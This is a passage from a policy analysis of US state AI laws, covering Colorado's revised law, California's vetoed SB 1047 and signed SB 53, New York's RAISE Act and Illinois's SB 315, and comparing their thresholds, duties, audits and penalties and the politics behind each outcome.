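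Unions and consumer groups kept the rights that matter most to people turned down for a job or a loan: to find out that a company used an automated system, to correct wrong information and to ask a human to review the decision. A coalition of unions and progressive groups called itself "cautiously optimistic" about the bill, according to News From The States' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law*. "Everybody lost and everybody won," Rodriguez said in KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026), adding that the bill had less consumer protection than he would have liked.

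EPIC was more critical. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), it argues that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements, including the duty of care, and exempted many of the organisations most likely to use automated decisions. It also objects that individuals can't sue a company for violating the act, although they couldn't under the 2024 law either.

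The loss of the testing requirements is the stronger part of this criticism. A rejected applicant can ask for a review of one decision but can't see whether the same system rejects older or disabled applicants more often. An impact assessment might have revealed such a pattern before the system harmed many people. The new law relies mostly on existing discrimination law to catch these patterns. The legislature expected enforcement to take less than half of one employee's time in the first year, with a budget of $46,190.

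### Connecticut's version of the same bill

Connecticut's bill, SB 2, started from the same draft as Colorado's. Connecticut's Senate passed it in 2024 and a revised version in 2025, but the House did not vote on either. After Governor Lamont threatened to veto the 2024 bill, it died when the session ended on 8 May, the day Colorado's House passed its own bill.

Lamont argued in 2024 that nobody yet understood AI well enough to regulate it and that "you shouldn't have one state doing it". His stated reasons were not mainly about how many businesses the bill covered. Polis shared the concern about states acting alone, warning in his signing letter that a patchwork of state laws could hold back innovation and competition. The two Democratic governors had similar doubts, but Lamont stopped a bill over his, while Polis signed one and asked legislators to fix it.

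Connecticut's bill therefore never got far enough for companies to have to prepare for a fixed start date, as they did in Colorado. Virginia's legislature got further with a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. When Colorado replaced its law in May 2026, Rodriguez said Colorado was still the only state to have passed such legislation.

The comparison only partly supports the argument about breadth. Bills covering many kinds of business had trouble in both states, but the governors' stated objections to one state acting alone would also apply to a narrow bill. Connecticut shows that a bill like this could fail even with no start date approaching and no lawsuit.

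### Whether the deadline and the lawsuit forced the repeal

One argument against breadth as the cause is that two years of complaints had produced only a five-month delay. The legislature replaced the law shortly before its session was due to end on 13 May, about seven weeks before the original law would take effect. By then, xAI and the Justice Department were already in court. Davis Wright Tremaine lists both the lawsuit and industry opposition among the reasons for the revision.

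Most of the final bill's contents predate xAI's lawsuit, which limits how much the lawsuit can explain. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised to narrow the law in June 2024, and the working group announced its framework in March 2026, the month before xAI sued. The final bill largely followed that framework, according to Inside Global Tech (2026). The lawsuit may still have made legislators more willing to pass the bill. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, another source of federal pressure, could have influenced the working group.

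The deadline mattered more, but it did not guarantee the result. When legislators faced a deadline in August 2025, they moved it, and they could have done so again. The court's order had also spared companies immediate enforcement on 30 June. But unlike in August, legislators now had a compromise that business and consumer groups had both helped write.

The deadline and the lawsuit help explain why the legislature acted in May 2026, but they explain less about why it dropped risk programmes and impact assessments or wrote special rules for hospitals, lenders and schools. Those changes reduced the cost of applying a law to many different businesses, the problem that Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had described two years earlier.

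## The governor's veto: California's SB 1047

Colorado's governor signed a bill he had serious doubts about and asked legislators to fix it later. Four months afterwards, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had doubts about SB 1047 and vetoed it on 29 September 2024, the day before his deadline. The bill would have put duties on far fewer companies than Colorado's law did. Both chambers had passed it comfortably, with most of the votes coming from Newsom's own party.

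### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned an existing model, or adjusted it with further training, would have taken on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computation thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

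The duties concerned "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

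Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut the model down. The bill let developers decide most of the protocol's content but required them to follow it. Before release, they would have had to assess the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

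The shutdown duty applied only to copies of a model that the developer controlled. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it, did not have to be able to shut down other people's copies.

From 2026, the bill would also have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model would have had to identify the customers who used it. The bill would have protected employees from retaliation for reporting dangers to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, even if their employer had broken no law.

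If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also sue for damages. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol and whether the developer had followed it. Tort law, which governs compensation for harm, already requires companies to take reasonable care, so Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that the bill mostly clarified an existing duty.

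### What Wiener gave up in August

Wiener had agreed to many of these limits only on 15 August, two weeks before the final votes. The table draws on *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, in which Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, listed the changes and the complaints behind them, and on Brookings for the change to the shutdown rule.

| Subject | Change | Concern it addressed |
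|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | Only after harm or an imminent threat | The state might punish companies before anything went wrong |
| False safety statements | Civil penalties instead of perjury | Developers might go to jail |
| Frontier Model Division | Removed, with its main tasks moved to an existing agency | Too much bureaucracy |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" | No company can foresee every harm |
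| Fine-tuning | No duties below $10 million, a floor no agency could change | Small developers adapt other companies' open models |
| Tests | Specified before release instead of before training | Companies work out the right tests as they go |
| Shutdown | Only models the developer controls | Nobody can recall an open model |
| Cloud computing | No uniform price schedule | Unintended effects on start-ups and larger companies |

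Wiener also tightened a few provisions, requiring developers to publish redacted protocols and adding civil penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented the facts.

The limit on penalties was the largest concession. Brookings says it significantly reduced the bill's power to protect people, since the state could no longer fine a company for careless practices alone. Before any harm occurred, the attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to stop violating the law.

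Two of the other concessions addressed objections that misread the bill. Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, had promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. But perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake about a model would not have counted. Researchers at Caltech had called the required level of confidence "virtually impossible", although the bill's text at the time said reasonable assurance did not mean full certainty.

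Wiener told KQED (*Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*, 2024) that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and the governor while the state had a huge budget deficit. The changes persuaded one important company to soften its position, but most of the bill's opponents did not change theirs.

### The supporters

Wiener described SB 1047 as a "light touch, commonsense measure" that would write the largest companies' voluntary promises into law. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by his office, lists three very different sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on catastrophic risk; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. Economic Security California Action wanted the bill's plan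 for a public computing cluster, according to an account by anonymous supporters of the bill on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

Several of the best-known researchers in the field also backed SB 1047. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that companies would not need a licence. Elon Musk of xAI said it was a "tough call" but that California "should probably pass" the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it too.

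In its 21 August letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) did not ask him to sign SB 1047, though some accounts count the company among the bill's supporters. It wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", and in the next sentence that it was "not certain of this". Anthropic liked the requirement that companies adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it. It still worried about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, unclear rules for auditors, and overly short deadlines for reporting incidents.

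Anthropic also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, saying they had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". The timing supports this, since Wiener introduced the bill early in the year and the most important concessions came in mid-August, after many opponents had taken public positions.

### The opponents

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development and deployment, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), the state's main business lobby, complained of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, published a joint letter objecting that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

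OpenAI (2024) argued mainly about who should regulate. It wrote that AI-assisted weapons were a matter of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with them, and that states would compete for the same few specialists. It also warned that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise a single provision (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). He was largely right, because OpenAI objected to state enforcement, not to the duties the bill imposed. He called the threat to leave a "tired argument", since the bill would apply to any company serving Californians, wherever it was based (Fortune, 2024).

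Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, ran a more confrontational public campaign. The firm claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of how much it cost. According to Brookings, this claim misread the bill's definition of a developer.

Academics had better arguments, especially about open models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the shutdown rule would destroy open-source AI. The bill's text at the time was ambiguous on this point, and Wiener's August amendment fixed it. Andrew Ng, also of Stanford, thought the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, which researchers need in order to find safety problems.

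Ng's objection still applied after the amendments. Brookings notes that people had removed the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore find that openly releasing a model with dangerous abilities was a failure of reasonable care. A cautious company could have decided to release nothing openly. Supporters could answer that a model able to help kill thousands of people should not be released openly, and that existing law might punish such a release anyway. But the effect on harmless open models would have depended on how much risk companies' lawyers were willing to accept.

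### Why the split ran through the Democratic Party

The most influential politicians who opposed the bill were from Wiener's own party. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, and she and seven other California House Democrats wrote to Newsom on 15 August. The next day Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" (Office of Nancy Pelosi, *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, 2024). San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener's, also asked for more work on the bill.

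Lofgren made the critics' case most carefully, in a letter to the bill's sponsor (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that nobody yet had standard tests to show whether a model could cause critical harm, so the bill based legal duties on science that did not exist. She also thought the bill focused on hypothetical disasters while ignoring discrimination, misinformation and sexual deepfakes, which were already hurting people. She cited a federal report that had just recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them.

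Lofgren still opposed the bill after the August amendments. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, that the bill had improved but should still fail. They argued that California could not keep out open models released in other states, and that controls on the physical materials for weapons would work better than controls on models. They also feared that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms would gain influence over the regulator.

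Some of this criticism is fair. Anthropic agreed that the science was immature and wrote that methods of reducing risk were still "in a state of rapid evolution". It concluded that the law should be flexible, while Lofgren concluded that the legislature should wait. They disagreed mostly about timing. Anthropic thought serious misuse might be only one to three years away and doubted Congress would act before then. Lofgren saw little evidence of such harm and thought Congress was already working on the subject.

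That difference doesn't follow party lines, which helps explain why Democrats took both sides. Members of Congress also had their own reason to prefer a federal law, since they would write it. Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged that they had fought to protect California's privacy and clean-air laws from federal preemption, but said that in this case the state should defer.

Local industry is another likely cause. Lofgren, Pelosi and Representative Ro Khanna, another signatory, represent the Bay Area, where many AI companies have their offices. But five of the eight who wrote to Newsom represented other parts of the state, so local industry can't be the whole explanation.

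Pelosi may also have had a personal motive for opposing the bill. KQED reported that observers expected Wiener to run for Pelosi's seat after she retired, perhaps against her daughter Christine. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) says that many people saw Pelosi's intervention as an attempt to weaken him. Pelosi denied this, saying the bill "has nothing to do with elections". Her statement opposing the bill relied on Lofgren's and Li's objections, which other people with no stake in the seat shared.

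The legislature passed the bill despite the pressure, with the Assembly, led by Rivas, approving it nine days after the date of the letter. That left Newsom as the only person opponents could still try to persuade.

### The veto message, argument by argument

Newsom opened his veto message with the industry, writing that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". This was a real consideration, but he gave no estimate of what the bill would cost anyone. A company could not have avoided the law by moving its headquarters. Lofgren had raised a more serious risk, that companies might withhold models from California, as Meta had recently done with some models in Europe.

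Newsom's main objection was that the bill regulated models by size. He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

The premise is sound, because the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger, and the bill gave regulators no way to cover dangerous models that were cheap to train. A state agency could have lowered the computation threshold, but it could not have changed the requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train. A model below that cost would have stayed outside the law even if it gave expert help with a biological weapon or matched the abilities of a covered model. According to Brookings, legislators added the cost test because computing gets cheaper, and a test of computation alone would eventually have caught small companies.

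But the danger of some small models is a reason to add rules for them, not to reject rules for large ones. Newsom gave no evidence that regulating large models would make people worry less about small ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so he was willing to accept it in at least one bill.

Astral Codex Ten went further and claimed that nobody opposed SB 1047 for doing too little about small models. This is almost true, since most critics feared the bill would burden small developers too much. But Lofgren and Eshoo had suggested that legislators look for ways to let small firms safely meet the same requirements as large ones.

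Newsom also objected that the bill did not account for how people used a model. Its requirements applied regardless of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and he said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". The developer of a large model that only answered questions about recipes would indeed have needed a protocol and a yearly audit, but a restaurant using the model would have had no duties.

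Regulating AI by use makes sense for hiring or lending, where the organisation using the system can check its own decisions. It works poorly against the harms SB 1047 targeted, because a terrorist seeking help with a weapon would ignore requirements such as impact assessments. Only the developer is in a position to take precautions. Use-based rules also cover far more businesses, as Colorado was already discovering.

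Newsom also asked for evidence in his veto message. He agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. This was a reasonable request, given the lack of agreed tests. But he did not say what analysis would be enough, and the bill would have produced some of the missing evidence by requiring companies to test their models and record the results.

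OpenAI, Lofgren and Pelosi had all argued that the federal government should handle the matter, but Newsom sided with Wiener on this point, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He also pointed to more than a dozen other AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days.

The veto message does not mention audits, the shutdown rule, the attorney general's lawsuits or open models, the issues that companies and researchers had complained about most. It therefore gave Wiener little idea of what to cut.

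### Explanations for the veto

The simplest explanation for the veto is that Newsom meant the reasons he gave, though his later decision on the size threshold makes that less likely for his main argument. His request for evidence is more credible because he acted on it. On the day of the veto, he announced that Li, the Berkeley computing dean Jennifer Chayes and the former California Supreme Court justice Tino Cuéllar would help the state develop rules for AI. The working group that followed published a report in 2025, and Newsom signed a bill based on it.

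That makes the wish for expert advice the best-supported of the stated reasons, but there are some reasons to doubt it. Newsom could have asked for advice while the bill was moving through the legislature. Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed* notes that two of the three experts he chose, Li and Chayes, had opposed the bill. Astral Codex Ten quotes a report that Li had founded a start-up with backing from Andreessen Horowitz. SB 53 also imposed different duties from SB 1047, in addition to being prepared differently, so Newsom may have been waiting for a lighter bill as much as for better evidence.

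Both sides lobbied hard over the bill, which Newsom said had "created its own weather system", and many supporters blamed opponents' lobbying for the veto. The anonymous sources in Astral Codex Ten point to Ron Conway, an investor who had helped organise technology companies against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and had given $200,000 to that campaign. They also name Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator. These sources had just lost the fight, and their account doesn't establish what any of the three told Newsom or whether it changed his mind. It does show that opponents had access to him and that he had reason to be grateful to at least one of them.

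The clearest trace of outside influence is in Newsom's veto message. Lofgren's letter to Wiener supported AI rules that "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom's message uses the same seven words. His staff may have borrowed the phrase from Lofgren, or both offices may have used a stock phrase. If they borrowed it, the influence came at least partly from a member of Congress making a public argument rather than a donor calling in a favour.

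Newsom began his veto message with California's economic dependence on the industry, so that dependence is partly a stated reason for the veto. The state's budget deficit gave him a further reason to avoid upsetting a large source of jobs and tax revenue. After the veto, Jennifer Barrera, president of the California Chamber of Commerce, said the bill would have put the state's position as a "global hub of innovation" at "tremendous risk" (CalChamber (2024)). But none of the bill's opponents had shown that a company would leave or how much the state would lose.

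Presidential ambition is the weakest explanation for the veto. Newsom was widely regarded as a likely candidate, and a national campaign needs rich donors, many of whom work in technology. But Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, according to Astral Codex Ten. Ambition would therefore explain signing the bill to please voters just as well as vetoing it to please donors.

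These explanations are compatible. A lobbyist can succeed by making a good argument, and a governor who fears for the state's economy may sincerely want more evidence before regulating its biggest companies. Newsom could have written the same veto message whether he was persuaded or pressured. Distinguishing the two would require a record of private discussions, but the published accounts rely on letters, donations and anonymous sources.

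### Why no override followed

The Assembly's journal shows that it was already in its final recess by 20 September, so most legislators had gone home when Newsom vetoed the bill. They had 60 calendar days to consider a veto, not counting joint recesses, according to the California State Assembly. They would have had to return to vote, and the two-year session was about to expire.

Supporters also lacked the votes to override the veto, since the bill had fallen five or six votes short of two-thirds in the Assembly, depending on the count. Democrats who had voted yes would have had to defy a governor of their own party on a bill that Pelosi opposed, and California's legislature almost never overrides vetoes. Newsom had promised to work with legislators on another bill, so Wiener had a better chance with a new one.

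## Rewriting frontier bills so that governors would sign

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and New York and Illinois then adopted most of its text. All three laws make the largest developers publish a safety plan and follow it. None adds a way to sue a developer for the harm its models cause.

The governors influenced these bills at different points. Newsom appointed experts whose advice shaped SB 53 before it passed. Hochul demanded a rewrite of New York's RAISE Act after it passed. Illinois's emergency management agency raised concerns while the bill was still in the legislature, and on the evening of the final vote, Pritzker said he looked forward to signing it.

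### What Newsom's experts recommended

Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report on 17 June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the report at length. The group advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines.

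Most of the group's proposals aimed to get information out of companies. It pointed to the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it. AI developers know the most about their own models, so the group wanted them to disclose the models' risks and the precautions they take. It also wanted developers to be required to report dangerous incidents, and users to be able to report them voluntarily. And it suggested protecting employees who report a danger even when their employer has broken no law, as when a company releases a model without following its own safety policy.

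The group went further than disclosure on one point, calling "transparency and independent risk assessment" essential for aligning commercial incentives with public welfare. MultiState reads this as support for third-party audits. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, the group's report also found that competition was undermining safety and that government had to intervene to prevent a race to the bottom.

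The group said no single threshold would be enough to decide which companies to regulate, and that officials should be able to change both the numbers and the type of measure. It cautioned against tests based on a company's size. Small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models, and a size test might also cover large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

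Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. A law based on disclosure and incident reporting would help produce the evidence he said was missing, so the report gave him a reason to sign a second bill without contradicting his veto.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53's central requirement is that each large frontier developer write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". In it, the company explains how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Frontier developers with $500 million or less in annual revenue only have to publish basic facts about a model, such as its languages and intended uses.

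Some of the information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Employees who work on these risks can report dangers or violations to the attorney general, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel.

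SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, be able to shut down their models, and not release unsafe ones. SB 53 has none of these duties and sets no standard for developers' safety frameworks. According to the committee's analysis, a developer only has to explain whether it manages catastrophic risks and, if so, how.

SB 53 is tougher than SB 1047 in one respect. It lets the attorney general seek a fine when a company fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, even if nobody has been hurt. After Wiener's August 2024 amendments, SB 1047 would have allowed fines only once there was harm or an imminent threat.

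### The September amendments

Wiener made the largest cuts on 5 September 2025, six days before the committee's second hearing and eight days before the final vote. The committee's analysis says they were meant to address opponents' concerns. Besides dropping the audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cutting the maximum fine to $1 million, he:

- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
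- took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers, leaving the Department of Technology to make recommendations to the legislature
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so outside testers have none under the law
- exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith
- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

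Under the revised incident-reporting rules, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovers its most dangerous model has been stolen could therefore wait to see whether anyone gets hurt before reporting it, though the state would probably want to know sooner.

Two of the changes went against the working group's advice. The group had emphasised independent evaluation, but Wiener removed the audits. It had also cautioned against defining developers by company size, but he raised the revenue threshold instead of removing it.

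If Newsom mainly wanted to sign a bill that followed his experts' advice, these amendments made SB 53 worse. They make more sense if he wanted a lighter bill, or if the bill's sponsor expected him to. There is no public record of Newsom asking for any particular cut, but in the press release from the governor's office, Wiener thanks him for "working with us to refine the legislation", so his office did take part in the drafting. The working group's leaders said in the same release that the law "moves us towards" their principles, a fairly measured endorsement.

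### Who supported SB 53 and who still objected

Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, along with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. The state's main union federation and the University of California supported SB 53.

Anthropic's position changed the most. In 2024 it told Newsom only that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In 2025 it became the first major AI developer to endorse SB 53, and praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also said the bill would formalise what it and other leading companies already did, and that without such a law, companies might cut back on safety to compete. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, told KQED that SB 53 was "a positive step" towards balanced regulation.

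Trade associations were harder to satisfy. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further, though the committee noted that some groups may not have had time to respond to his latest changes.

In a joint letter, these last three groups used the working group's report to argue against the bill, saying that a revenue test would miss a company like DeepSeek. Their concern was valid, but they overstated it by writing as if the bill ignored smaller developers altogether. A developer below the revenue threshold still has to report incidents and protect whistleblowers if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

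Their other complaints were about details. They said a $1 million penalty was too much for a "possible paperwork error", wanted 60 days to correct violations, and said companies might not know all the facts of an incident within 15 days. The Chamber of Commerce had objected to liability in SB 1047 but could not do so again, because Wiener had left it out of the new bill.

### New York: a signature in exchange for a new text

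Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. In a memo on the original bill, Bores listed four things AI companies needed to do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The bill no longer included the third-party review or the employee protections when the legislature passed it in June 2025. According to MultiState, Bores's office thought New York's labour law already protected most of the employees those protections would have covered.

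The remaining bill was still stronger than SB 53. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing to train, regardless of the developer's revenue. It also covered some "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047's penalties, set at 10% and 30% of computing costs, would have come to the same amounts for a model with $100 million in computing costs.

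Hochul replied in December by proposing to replace the whole bill with text almost identical to SB 53, according to people who had seen her proposal and spoke to Axios. AI companies had been pressing for a closer match with California, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, and a super PAC had begun running ads against Bores, who was running for Congress. MultiState says Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused.

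At first neither side compromised. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the governor treated her text as a best offer and legislators thought it too weak. The two sides settled in time for her to sign on 19 December.

The sponsors kept their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although Hochul had proposed California's 15 days. Companies must also report when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Safety plans must describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each risk, while California requires them to describe only how it "approaches" each one. The new wording should make it harder for a company to comply by writing a page of general principles.

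The sponsors' most valuable gain may be a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers. The office can write regulations and may consider requiring companies to report or publish more, so the state can tighten some of its rules without passing another bill. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend that legislators change the law's definitions.

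In return, the sponsors gave up the ban on releasing unsafe models, coverage of distilled models, and the test based on computing cost. City & State New York notes that many AI developers raise millions or billions from investors while earning little, and that Chinese companies tend to have lower revenue, so a revenue test can miss both. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million.

Hochul's reason, given in her signing memorandum, was that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a fair criticism of a ban based on "unreasonable risk", a term a court would have had to interpret. But it doesn't explain why the fines had to fall by 90%, since a $10 million fine is as specific as a $1 million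 fine.

On 6 January 2026, legislators introduced the chapter amendment that carried out the bargain; the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the article that the first bill created and replaces it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

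Both sponsors called the result a victory. Gounardes told City & State New York that it was the strongest law in the country. Bores said they had shown that SB 53 was "merely a first step", not the upper limit some in the industry had claimed.

### Illinois: the same template with an audit

Illinois legislators tried several versions. Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat, first proposed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which covered frontier developers and large chatbot providers and included third-party audits. A Senate bill with the same title as the final law, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026. SB 315, which Didech sponsored in the House and Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored in the Senate, kept the audits but left out chatbots.

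OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 throughout (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). This was a large change for OpenAI, which argued in 2024 that states should leave frontier safety to the federal government. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee in April 2026 that the federal government was still well placed to lead. But she also said that Illinois, California and New York could develop "aligned frameworks" that would help set a national direction (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

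The main dispute was over the audit. TechNet's Ninia Linero told legislators that the bill would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications to guide them. Didech replied that a legislative working group had looked into whether qualified auditors existed, and that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work.

The objection has some merit. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. Legislators responded with amendments on auditors' qualifications, what the audit covers and how company secrets are protected. These amendments also addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic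 and the emergency management agency. Another amendment delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028.

Under the final law, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require that this happen at its offices and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

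### The four bills compared

The table shows the RAISE Act as amended in 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
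| Main duty | Take reasonable care, keep a shutdown ability, release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a detailed safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Third-party audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
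| Liability for harm | Attorney general could sue for damages | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum penalty for a first violation would always have been above $10 million. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, and would probably deter such a company less than the publicity.

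### Whether weaker bills do better

Governors were more willing to sign weaker bills, but legislatures passed strong ones too. California's legislature passed SB 1047, and New York's passed the original RAISE Act. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed a weaker bill, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators had agreed to weaken it.

Illinois's SB 315 suggests that an extra duty does not always reduce a bill's support. It contained a duty that California had removed from SB 53 days before the final vote and that New York had dropped from its bill before passage. SB 315 still did much better than SB 53, passing the Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, and the governor was pleased to sign it.

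But Illinois's SB 315 is still far weaker than SB 1047, since it has no release ban, shutdown requirement or suits for damages. Its enactment shows that a governor and nearly a whole legislature will accept an audit requirement, but not whether they would accept liability. No governor has yet signed a frontier bill that includes liability.

The Illinois audit is also narrower than the one in SB 1047. Illinois auditors check whether a company has complied with the law's transparency rules and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. SB 1047's auditors would have checked compliance with a bill that required reasonable care, a much more open-ended standard. A company that already follows its published policies has little to fear from the Illinois audit, especially with more than a year to prepare.

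Another possible reason for the difference is that Illinois had less to lose economically. Newsom's veto message stressed the industry's importance to California, but nobody in the Illinois debate seems to have argued that the state's economy depended on frontier developers.

### Template, revenue threshold and uniform rules

By the time Illinois voted, the largest developers had been subject to California's law for almost five months. The California, New York and Illinois laws share their definition of catastrophic risk, their thresholds and most of their duties. The statement of purpose in another Illinois General Assembly bill also includes a sentence, almost the same as one in New York's amended act, saying that safety will depend on developers "taking due care".

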